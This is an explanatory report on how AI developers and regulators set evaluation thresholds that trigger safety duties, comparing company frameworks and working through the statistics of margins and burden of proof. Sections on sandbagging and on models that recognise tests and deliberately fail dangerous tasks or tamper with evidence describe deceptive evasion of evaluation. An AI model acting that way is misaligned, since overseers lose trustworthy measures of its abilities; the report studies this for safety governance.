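# Thresholds on AI evaluation results that oblige someone to act: how they are set, who must act, and how the duty is enforced

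## What a threshold-triggered duty is

A threshold-triggered duty is an obligation on a named person or body that begins when an evaluation of an AI system reaches a threshold. An evaluation is a test or measurement of what the system can do, tends to do, or does in use. A threshold is a result or level of capability that someone has set in advance as the point for action. AI companies write such duties into the policies for their most capable models, legislators have begun to write them into law, and hospitals, banks and public bodies have their own versions for the AI tools they use.

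Four kinds of actor take part. The developer is the company that trains a model (EU law calls it the provider). The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whoever built it. An outside evaluator tests models, or checks a company's own tests, without belonging to the company. For example, the research organisation METR tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without DeepSeek's involvement. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information or punish a breach. A company's role affects what it can do. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model is a deployer, and it can switch the chatbot off but usually cannot retrain the model.

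### Origins

Anthropic credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, the research group that METR grew out of. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and was the first from a major AI company. In it, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the safety measures it had ready. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the reasoning for other developers, and OpenAI published its first framework before the end of the year.

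Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the duty as a conditional promise. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it delays release or further training until it does. Part of the appeal is political, since people who think dangerous models are close and people who think they may never arrive can make the same promise. The sceptics can agree because they expect to pay for little beyond the tests. METR made the same case in 2023, but added that it depends on the tests being accurate enough to show which side is right.

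At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Four more companies joined later. Twenty-seven countries at the summit agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

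About a dozen published policies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) compares twelve of them. Nine contain capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve address accountability, up from ten in METR's count that March. These counts record whether a policy contains an element and give little indication of how strong it is. For example, xAI is among the twelve on accountability, though its policy lists steps that the company "may" take if it learns of an imminent and serious threat. METR also quotes two legal texts that existed by then, the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish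 and comply with a framework of this kind.

### The six parts

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot, and once a month its staff send the chatbot 500 requests for dangerous help. If it answers more than 5, the head of safety must restrict the service within 24 hours and tell the board.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The evaluation whose result counts | 500 requests for dangerous help, sent monthly |
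| Threshold | The result that calls for action | More than 5 answered |
| Determination | The formal decision that the threshold has or has not been crossed | Somebody reads the replies and signs off the count |
| Required action | What must follow, and by when | Restrict the service within 24 hours; tell the board |
| Duty holder | The person or body that must act | The head of safety |
| Means of enforcement | What happens if the duty holder does not act | The board can overrule or dismiss the head of safety |

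METR proposed a similar breakdown in 2023, with five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It has no separate component for the determination or the duty holder. The omission is understandable when a company is drafting its first policy, since the company as a whole is making the promise. It matters more once a real result arrives and several people have to work out which of them must act.

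### What fails when a part is missing

**Measurement.** If nobody runs the monthly test, the duty never begins, however dangerous the chatbot becomes. A less obvious failure is a test that measures the wrong thing. For example, nobody can directly test whether a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon, because that would require novices to try it, some with the model and some without. The Carnegie Endowment describes the substitutes: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, and, most commonly, questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous in this way, but a good score does not establish that it is.

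**Threshold.** Suppose the company runs the test without first fixing a number. The chatbot answers 9 requests, and the staff argue about whether 9 is a lot while customers are waiting and the product is on sale. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also says that no set of predefined tests is likely to catch every risk reliably, so companies may have to weigh unexpected findings and expert forecasts as well.

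A precise threshold can still be set at the wrong level. Suppose the company considers an answer rate of 1 in 100 dangerous, so it acts only when the chatbot answers more than 5 of 500 test requests. If each request is an independent draw, a chatbot that answers 1 request in 100 will exceed that line in only about 38 of 100 monthly tests. With the line at more than 1 answer, the test would catch that chatbot about 96 times in 100. The gap between the result that triggers action and the level thought dangerous is called the safety margin. This margin also causes false alarms, since a much safer chatbot that answers 1 request in 500 would exceed the lower line about 26 times in 100. METR raised this problem for real evaluations in 2023, doubting that developers could yet build tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

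**Determination.** Somebody has to decide what counts as an answer. If a reply gives half a recipe and then refuses to go on, one reader may count it and another may not, and when the total is near the threshold of 5, that choice can decide whether the duty is triggered. The company could also change the test. Suppose the staff find 8 answers, decide that several requests were badly worded, rewrite them, run the test again and get 4. They may be right about the wording. METR (2024) thinks that pausing to build better tests will often be the right response to a first warning, since the alternative may be costly protection against a risk that doesn't exist. But it warns that developers will be under pressure to design the new tests to give the result they want.

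Under Anthropic's first policy, if a test gave a warning before the company had the next level of security ready, the company would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write new tests, but it had to amend the policy, with its board's approval, before training resumed. The board could still approve a change made for convenience, but the people who wanted to continue training could not make that change alone.

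A threshold-triggered duty has to specify the required action. Otherwise, the head of safety could meet it by adding a warning to the help page. Google DeepMind's framework had a similar gap in 2024. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, it listed dangerous capability levels and protective measures but left the company to decide case by case which measures went with which level. OpenAI and Anthropic had already linked specific measures to specific levels, and Google DeepMind said at the time that it planned to do the same in a later version.

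**Duty holder.** If the rule assigns the duty only to "the company", the engineers and the lawyers can each assume that the other group is restricting the service. Naming one person solves this, provided that person has the power to act. A head of safety who needs the head of product's consent to restrict the chatbot can't carry out the duty alone, and will probably spend the 24 hours in meetings trying to get it. In real policies, the group that studies the evidence often doesn't make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

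In the example, the board enforces the duty by dismissing a head of safety who ignores the result. But the board learns of the result from the head of safety, so the duty goes unenforced if that person stays silent. One remedy is to have the testers report to senior leaders themselves. According to METR, Magic, a small developer of coding models, makes its engineering team responsible for telling the leadership and the board immediately if a model passes its performance thresholds. Amazon has its testing team report to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

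All of these people work for, or answer to, the company that made the promise. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. A company can rewrite its policy, and no outsider can compel it to keep the old one unless a law or a contract gives them the right. Contracts can provide part of the enforcement. For example, Anthropic's first policy required the companies that distribute its models to accept the same or similar safety measures.

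### Capability, safeguards and events in use

The invented company's rule is a safeguard threshold, which sets how well a protection must work. In this case, the measure is how often the chatbot's refusals fail. A real example is xAI's release rule, which requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test.

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do without its safeguards, so developers have to test for it differently from how they test the safeguards themselves. As Anthropic explained in 2023, testers judging capability must get past the model's training to refuse, because someone who stole the model could easily remove that training. To judge safeguards, they leave the refusals and misuse detection on and attack the whole system as a real adversary would. Five hundred refusals in a row would be strong evidence that the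 safeguards work, but would reveal very little about the model's capability.

Most company policies apply two thresholds in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the first as a capability threshold, which identifies models that need strong safeguards. The second determines whether those safeguards are good enough for the developer to release the model or train it further. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this is the developers' own account of their practice. The sequence means they don't have to put strong safeguards on weak models. It also makes an error at the first step serious, because a model wrongly placed below the capability threshold may never be checked against the second.

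Thresholds on events in use don't require a test score. The duty is triggered when, for example, a user obtains working instructions for a weapon, a hospital's tool misses more fractures in a month than the hospital allows, or an outsider reports a new way to get around a model's refusals. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to promptly fix any flaw it learned of that could enable a catastrophe, and suggested doing so within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. Applying that guideline requires someone to estimate the time, probably in a hurry.

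### Before release and after it

A developer can act on test results most easily before release, because no customer depends on the model yet. Testing should start well before the release date, since a model can do harm while still in training if somebody steals it, and the developer's own staff may use it for months before the public does. Anthropic's 2023 schedule called for tests at least every three months, and also after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of the computing power used to train a model that also counts improvements in training methods.

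The calendar rule exists because results go out of date. Users find better prompts and connect models to new tools, so a model that failed a dangerous task in March may complete it in September without further training. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and Microsoft commits to reassessing the models its framework covers at least every six months.

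Monitoring after release shows what people actually do with the system, which tests cannot. Acting on the findings is harder, because a restriction at that stage interrupts paying customers, some of whom may rely on the service for work unrelated to the danger. Anthropic planned that if a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop supplying new customers, then check existing uses for anything that amounted to an emergency. It expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether.

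A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, gives up most of these options. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusals, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the developer discovers only after release that such a model crosses a threshold, the duty can still require someone to warn the public or a government, but not to withdraw the model.

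## How thresholds are written

A developer can write a threshold as a description or as a number. A description sets out what a dangerous model could do, and the developer chooses the tests that would reveal it. A numeric threshold specifies the test and the score. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all describe their weapons thresholds in words. Meta also publishes scores for some of the tests behind its decisions, and xAI and Magic rely more on scores.

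### One danger in four wordings

All four of the larger developers have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so their wording is easy to compare. The table below paraphrases four texts: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

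| Developer | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | The model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | For new weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
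| OpenAI | High: the model gives a novice with basic relevant training enough help to create a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | For High, the tools available in 2021 |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill can succeed at complex laboratory work, or make a weak attack worse; skilled, well-funded groups can produce high-impact agents equivalent to known ones | A group with extensive resources can develop a new biological agent meaningfully faster | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI |
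| Google DeepMind | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | Reference scenarios |

The baseline, shown in the last column, matters more each year. OpenAI fixed its baseline in 2021, before the public had chatbots that could answer such questions. If a company instead compared each model only with last year's, the danger could keep growing through small increases that never reached the threshold. Anthropic also fixes a date, but only for new weapons, so for known weapons its staff have to decide whether "significantly help" means more help than a search engine gives or more than the previous model gave.

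The companies' thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. At OpenAI, a model reaches High if it helps a novice create a known threat. Anthropic's lower threshold covers making or obtaining a weapon and then using it. A model that could guide a student through production but could not help with spreading the product would therefore be High at OpenAI but might stay below Anthropic's threshold.

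Meta and OpenAI both use the labels "high" and "critical", but they define them differently. At OpenAI, a Critical model is more capable than a High one. Meta rates a model high if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of its weapons scenarios, from the easiest to the hardest. It rates a model critical if the danger arises during development, or if release would enable an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out and Meta cannot reduce that risk. So a model that could help experts design a new pathogen is Critical at OpenAI, but it could be high at Meta if the danger came only with release. Meta describes its ratings as a judgement of risk before any safeguards, yet part of its definition of critical depends on whether safeguards would work.

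Much of a threshold's meaning depends on qualifiers such as "substantially" and "meaningful". Meta defines "substantially contribute" as "a material factor" in an outcome, which replaces one vague term with another. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI gives no details of its capability tests, so a reader can't tell what result would count as "meaningful" help. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is clearer because footnotes give examples. In these, the well-funded team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the specialists it lacks number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The examples don't specify a test score, but they rule out some convenient interpretations.

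Some thresholds depend partly on how a model is used. Anthropic has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Staff could push a model over that threshold without further training by giving it more access. Testing the model alone would not detect this, so the company also has to track how its staff use the model.

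### Frameworks that state numbers

Meta's cybersecurity testing starts with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets ten attempts to break into a small practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Meta requires harder tests for this risk only if the model's success rate reaches 75% in at least one category of simple exercise. Otherwise, it rates the model "moderate or lower". Allowing ten attempts makes the threshold much easier to reach. If the attempts are independent and the exercises equally hard, a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts will reach 75% over ten.

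A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta won't deploy it in that form until harder tests are complete. One test requires the model to move through a corporate-scale network without setting off an alarm, and another requires it to write working code that exploits a critical flaw in widely used software. A single success confirms the high rating.

These thresholds are clear, but the strongest models may already be far beyond them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. Meta's rule would very probably give a high rating both to a model that can do this and to a much weaker model that helped develop only one working exploit, so the rating doesn't distinguish between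 them.

Meta sets numerical minimums for its safeguards against biological weapons. On BioTIER, a question set that includes information useful for making such weapons, a model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. When testers use known tricks to get past the model's refusals, the minimum is 40% "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set.

That second figure has at least two readings. Suppose testers use five tricks, and each one independently gets a dangerous answer to 30% of the questions. The model is safe against any single trick on 70% of the questions, well above 40%, so it passes on that reading. But an attacker can try all five tricks, and only 17% of the questions stay safe against all of them, so on the other reading the model fails badly. Meta promises to describe the attacks and results in its published reports, which should help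 readers see which reading it chose. It also calls these figures illustrative and reserves the right to change them.

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions answered, from its August 2025 framework, looks stricter than Meta's 80%. But xAI's test is internal and the questions differ from Meta's, so an outsider can't tell which company asks for more. xAI also set a limit on dishonesty, using MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The limit is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. A model that lied in 49 of 100 test cases would meet it, which is a reminder that a precise threshold can still be a very lenient one.

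Magic used a number only to decide when to begin serious testing. Under its 2024 policy, once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, Magic commits to putting in place a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before substantial further development or public release. The score has no direct connection to weapons, but it is a cheap sign that the model has become generally capable. For a small company, this is a sensible way to avoid paying for expensive tests too early. However, a model might become dangerous in biology while still scoring below 50% on programming.

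### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, proposes a way to connect the two kinds of number. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The company first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then sets the two thresholds together so that if the risk indicator reaches X, the control indicator must reach Y, the level that brings the remaining risk back within the tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum's approach also follows a capability threshold with a safeguard threshold, but in SaferAI's framework the company calculates the second number from the first.

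The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the risk indicator is a model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and X is 40%, the average score of human experts. The company estimates that 2,000 people a year will try to get help with a weapon from a model at that level, and that 1 in 10,000 of those who get help will carry out an attack. Without safeguards, that means 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years.

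The company tolerates one attack in a thousand years, or 0.001 a year. Dividing 0.001 by 0.2 gives 0.005, so the safeguards may let through at most 0.5% of these people. The control threshold Y is therefore to stop at least 99.5% of them. In general, if N people try each year, a fraction p of those who get help would attack, and T is the tolerated number of attacks a year, the safeguards must stop at least a fraction 1 − T/(N × p) of those who try.

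Now suppose a later model scores 70%, and the company thinks its help would lead to an attack 1 time in 1,000. Without safeguards, the model would cause 2 attacks a year, so the safeguards would have to stop 99.95% of attempts. To be 95% confident that they do, testers would need about 6,000 independent attempts in a row without a safeguard failure, compared with about 600 for a 99.5% requirement.

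A threshold's strictness also depends on whether it counts requests or attackers. If it permits safeguards to let through 0.5% of single requests, and each attacker makes ten independent requests, about 4.9% of attackers will get at least one through.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are guesses, because nobody can measure the chance that a person with a chatbot's help will carry out an attack. A company under pressure to release a model could choose a lower figure. But once the company publishes its estimates, other people can dispute each one, which they can't do if it says only that its safeguards are sufficient.

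Meta's rules on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down, come close to pairing a trigger with a standard the model must then meet. One trigger is a model that can complete, in most cases, software tasks that would take a human professional two hours or more. The acceptance criteria include a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by models that act on their own. Meta does not state the tolerance that connects the trigger to these criteria, so readers can't tell why it chose 40% over 60%, or whether a model that can work alone for two days should have to meet a higher standard than one that can manage two hours.

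The other large developers describe both the threshold and the required response in words. OpenAI pairs High capability in biology with security controls and misuse safeguards that meet its own High standard. Anthropic pairs each threshold with "a strong argument" that the danger is under control, though its text includes some outside reference points. For new weapons, Anthropic expects the argument to need security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels that the research institute RAND has defined for protecting model weights.

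### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests and lists of controls

Anthropic started with much more specific rules. Its 2023 policy relied on prespecified evaluations, which its board had to approve, and on a sixfold safety margin. Each evaluation was meant to trigger a warning early enough that a model with six times as much effective compute would still fall short of the dangerous level. Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model just below the warning line in one round should have stayed below the dangerous level until the next.

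In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both the tests chosen in advance and the buffer. According to its changelog, tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve each one had become impractical. The company dropped the buffer because it concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict precisely how much room to leave. Since then it has asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold, with informal estimates of what further scaling would add.

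The change followed a year in which Anthropic hadn't fully kept its own rules. The company disclosed at the time that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not give confident predictions, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. It defended its approach to the buffer by arguing that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

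These admissions support both sides. Nobody knew how to measure the buffer, so keeping it would have given readers false confidence. But the delay came to light because the policy set a three-month limit and the interval was three months and three days, whereas a promise to test "regularly" would have left no clear breach to disclose. Anthropic responded by extending the limit to six months, saying that frequent deadlines had forced its teams to rush.

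Anthropic loosened its tests for whether a model is dangerous in 2024, but did not loosen the protections required for dangerous models until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still built on AI Safety Level Standards, sets of technical and operational measures that became stricter as models became more capable. The 2026 rewrite, which also weakened the promise to pause, kept these levels only as labels for protections already in place. Anthropic found a list of specific controls "overly rigid" for future models, and now prefers to state what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

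Anthropic acknowledges this drawback, writing that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's and that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues that honesty about limits is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

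OpenAI similarly argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

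### Numbers and descriptions under pressure

The best argument for numerical thresholds is that outsiders can check them, but that requires outsiders to be able to take the measurement. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Only OpenAI has the records to work that out. Meta measures acceleration partly by whether models reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' publication. Publication dates and many scores are public, so outsiders could do much of that check.

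Developers can deliberately train a model for a public test, or the questions may end up in the training data by accident. For this reason, Meta keeps some of its safety tests away from the teams that train its models, though secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating a test. A model may also perform differently when it is being tested. OpenAI tracks this as "sandbagging" and, where it can't overcome the problem, plans to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Someone then has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, because the measured score is not enough to decide it.

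Thresholds written as descriptions rather than scores stay usable for longer as models improve. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025 and could still apply it to a far stronger model, Astra, in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI concluded from test results and expert opinion that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met it. The threshold doesn't include a score, so no published score separates the two conclusions.

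OpenAI's wording of the threshold also shifted slightly between documents. Its framework requires working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or entirely new attack strategies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This may just be simpler phrasing for the public, but a model that needed a person to approve its plan and then worked alone would fit the second version better than the first. In this case the looser reading led OpenAI to be cautious. Another company, or OpenAI at another time, could use the same freedom to conclude that a model had not met the threshold.

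Companies also revise thresholds written as descriptions. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework. A company that revises a description just as its models approach it may be correcting a real mistake, and Anthropic's published reasons read that way. But the size of such a change is harder for an outsider to judge than a numerical threshold's move from 75% to 85%.

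Numerical thresholds therefore seem best suited to the beginning of the process. If a simple score triggers harder tests, as at Meta and Magic, a false alarm takes up some staff time and may delay a launch, so the company can set the threshold low. Finding a score that means a model could help someone start an epidemic is much harder, and a company that claimed to have one would probably be overconfident.

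The case for numerical thresholds is stronger for safeguards, because testers can attack them directly and count the failures. Yet Anthropic currently sets a relative standard for the filters that screen requests and answers. They must be at least as robust as an earlier version, its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anyone who could run both versions could check this, but an outsider would need Anthropic to provide them.

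## How a company decides that a threshold has been crossed

A company almost never relies on a test score alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff choose the tests, try to draw out everything the model can do, allow for chance variation in the results, leave a safety margin, weigh the scores against other evidence, and write a finding for a senior person to approve. A different choice at any of these steps can change the conclusion, and people outside the company usually see only the finding.

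### From a score to a finding

Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, its score no longer shows how capable it is. Tests of AI research skill now have this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A company can then build harder tests, which takes time, or turn to indirect evidence such as the pace of its own research.

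The score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model does better with good prompts, the right software tools and extra training on similar tasks. Anthropic's early policy allotted 1% of compute to this work. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a requirement that testers match the effort they expect from an attacker. That seems the better standard, since an attacker has no reason to stop at 1%. But staff have to guess how hard attackers will try, and if they guess too low, the model looks less capable than it is.

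Companies use expert judgement where tests leave gaps, and they often get it by asking their own staff. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a staff survey to conclude that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

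Later surveys produced much higher numbers. In October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for another model. They answered with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

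Output records avoid the problem of self-report, but they are hard to convert into a measure of research progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with this calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose.

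Anthropic normally publishes its written finding in a Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed each relevant threshold. The report describes the models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. Subject experts draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

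### Sampling error and the safety margin

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete at least half of a large class of laboratory-planning tasks. Testers draw 40 of these tasks at random, and the company acts if the model completes at least 20. A model that can complete 55% of the whole class is over the threshold, but it may by chance complete fewer than 20 of the 40 tasks drawn.

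If the tasks are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes is C(40, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 40. When p is 0.55, the chances for k from 0 to 19 add up to 21.3%, so the company would miss this dangerous model about one time in five. It can reduce that risk by acting at 16 successes instead of 20.

| Model's true success rate | Company acts at 20 of 40 (50%) | Company acts at 16 of 40 (40%) |
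|---|---|---|
| 55%, above the dangerous level | Misses the model 21.3% of the time | Misses it 2.0% of the time |
| 35%, below the dangerous level | False alarm 3.6% of the time | False alarm 30.5% of the time |

The margin makes misses rarer but causes many more false alarms. A larger test reduces both. With 400 tasks and the trigger back at 50%, the company would miss the 55% model about 2% of the time and would almost never stop the 35% model. But somebody has to write and grade the extra 360 tasks, and the tasks must be different enough to count as separate evidence, since testers learn little more from forty versions of the same puzzle than from one.

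Repeating the test can also undo the protection. Suppose staff run it twice, with fresh tasks each time, and keep the lower score. At the 50% trigger, they would miss the 55% model 38% of the time. A company can prevent this by deciding how it will combine the results before the first run.

These calculations account only for chance. The margin also has to allow for weak elicitation and for any capability the model gains before the next round of tests, and no formula can calculate either amount. This difficulty led Anthropic to drop its sixfold buffer.

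### The burden of proof

Suppose the model completes 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%. One company acts only when the evidence shows danger. It requires at least 27 completed tasks before it acts, because a model exactly at the 50% line would score that high by luck less than 2.5% of the time. Another company acts unless the evidence rules danger out. By the same standard, it releases the model only if the score is 13 or lower. The first company would therefore release this model and the second would hold it back, as they would for any score from 14 to 26.

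Both rules are often wrong on a test this small. The company that waits for proof of danger would act on the 55% model only about 8% of the time, and the one that waits for proof of safety would hold back the harmless 35% model about 56% of the time.

The burden of proof also affects a company's incentive to test carefully. If the company has to act only when danger is proven, it benefits from small or careless tests, which are unlikely to prove anything. If it has to rule danger out, weak evidence keeps the model off the market, so it has a reason to pay for better tests. This seems a strong argument for requiring companies to show that a model is safe, at least where a mistake could be catastrophic and a delay would cost only money.

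Real decisions mix the two. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold, before deciding that it was. METR's review of the February Risk Report shows that a finding can be correct and still fail the stricter test. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

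### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model tries equally hard whether or not it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately fail dangerous tasks, or behave well until the test is over.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured the first requirement, recognition. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge, but the result shows that a 2025 model often could have.

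If the model with a true success rate of 55% recognises a third of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails them, its expected score falls to about 37%. Even with the trigger at 40%, the company would miss it 61% of the time. A larger test makes a miss more likely, because it reduces only the random error. With 400 tasks, the company would miss the model about 91% of the time and would be more confident in the wrong answer.

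The remedy is therefore better tests, such as tasks copied closely from real work, rather than more tests. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its own standard on sabotage, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also expects that models may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment once AI can automate research, and it recommends that developers then consider whether the models have tampered with the evidence.

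### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been hard to define and to measure. The concern behind it is that if AI speeds up AI research enough, every other danger could arrive before people have prepared for it.

The policy contains two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

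- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The doubling holds against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

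The conditions in this list have different standards of proof. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but the link to automation only has to be plausible.

In the policy, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9 times. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

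Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more with a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays on its old path, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour, because progress grows with the square root of labour. She estimates that doubling overall progress would take 4 to 9 times the labour, rising to perhaps 10 as the easy discoveries run out. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, though both numbers are very uncertain.

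### Which baseline counts

Anthropic revised the threshold twice in 2026. On 2 April it changed how it would put the threshold into practice, and described the revision as mostly clarification, with some changes of substance to match its original intent. On 8 July it decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was steady or slowing.

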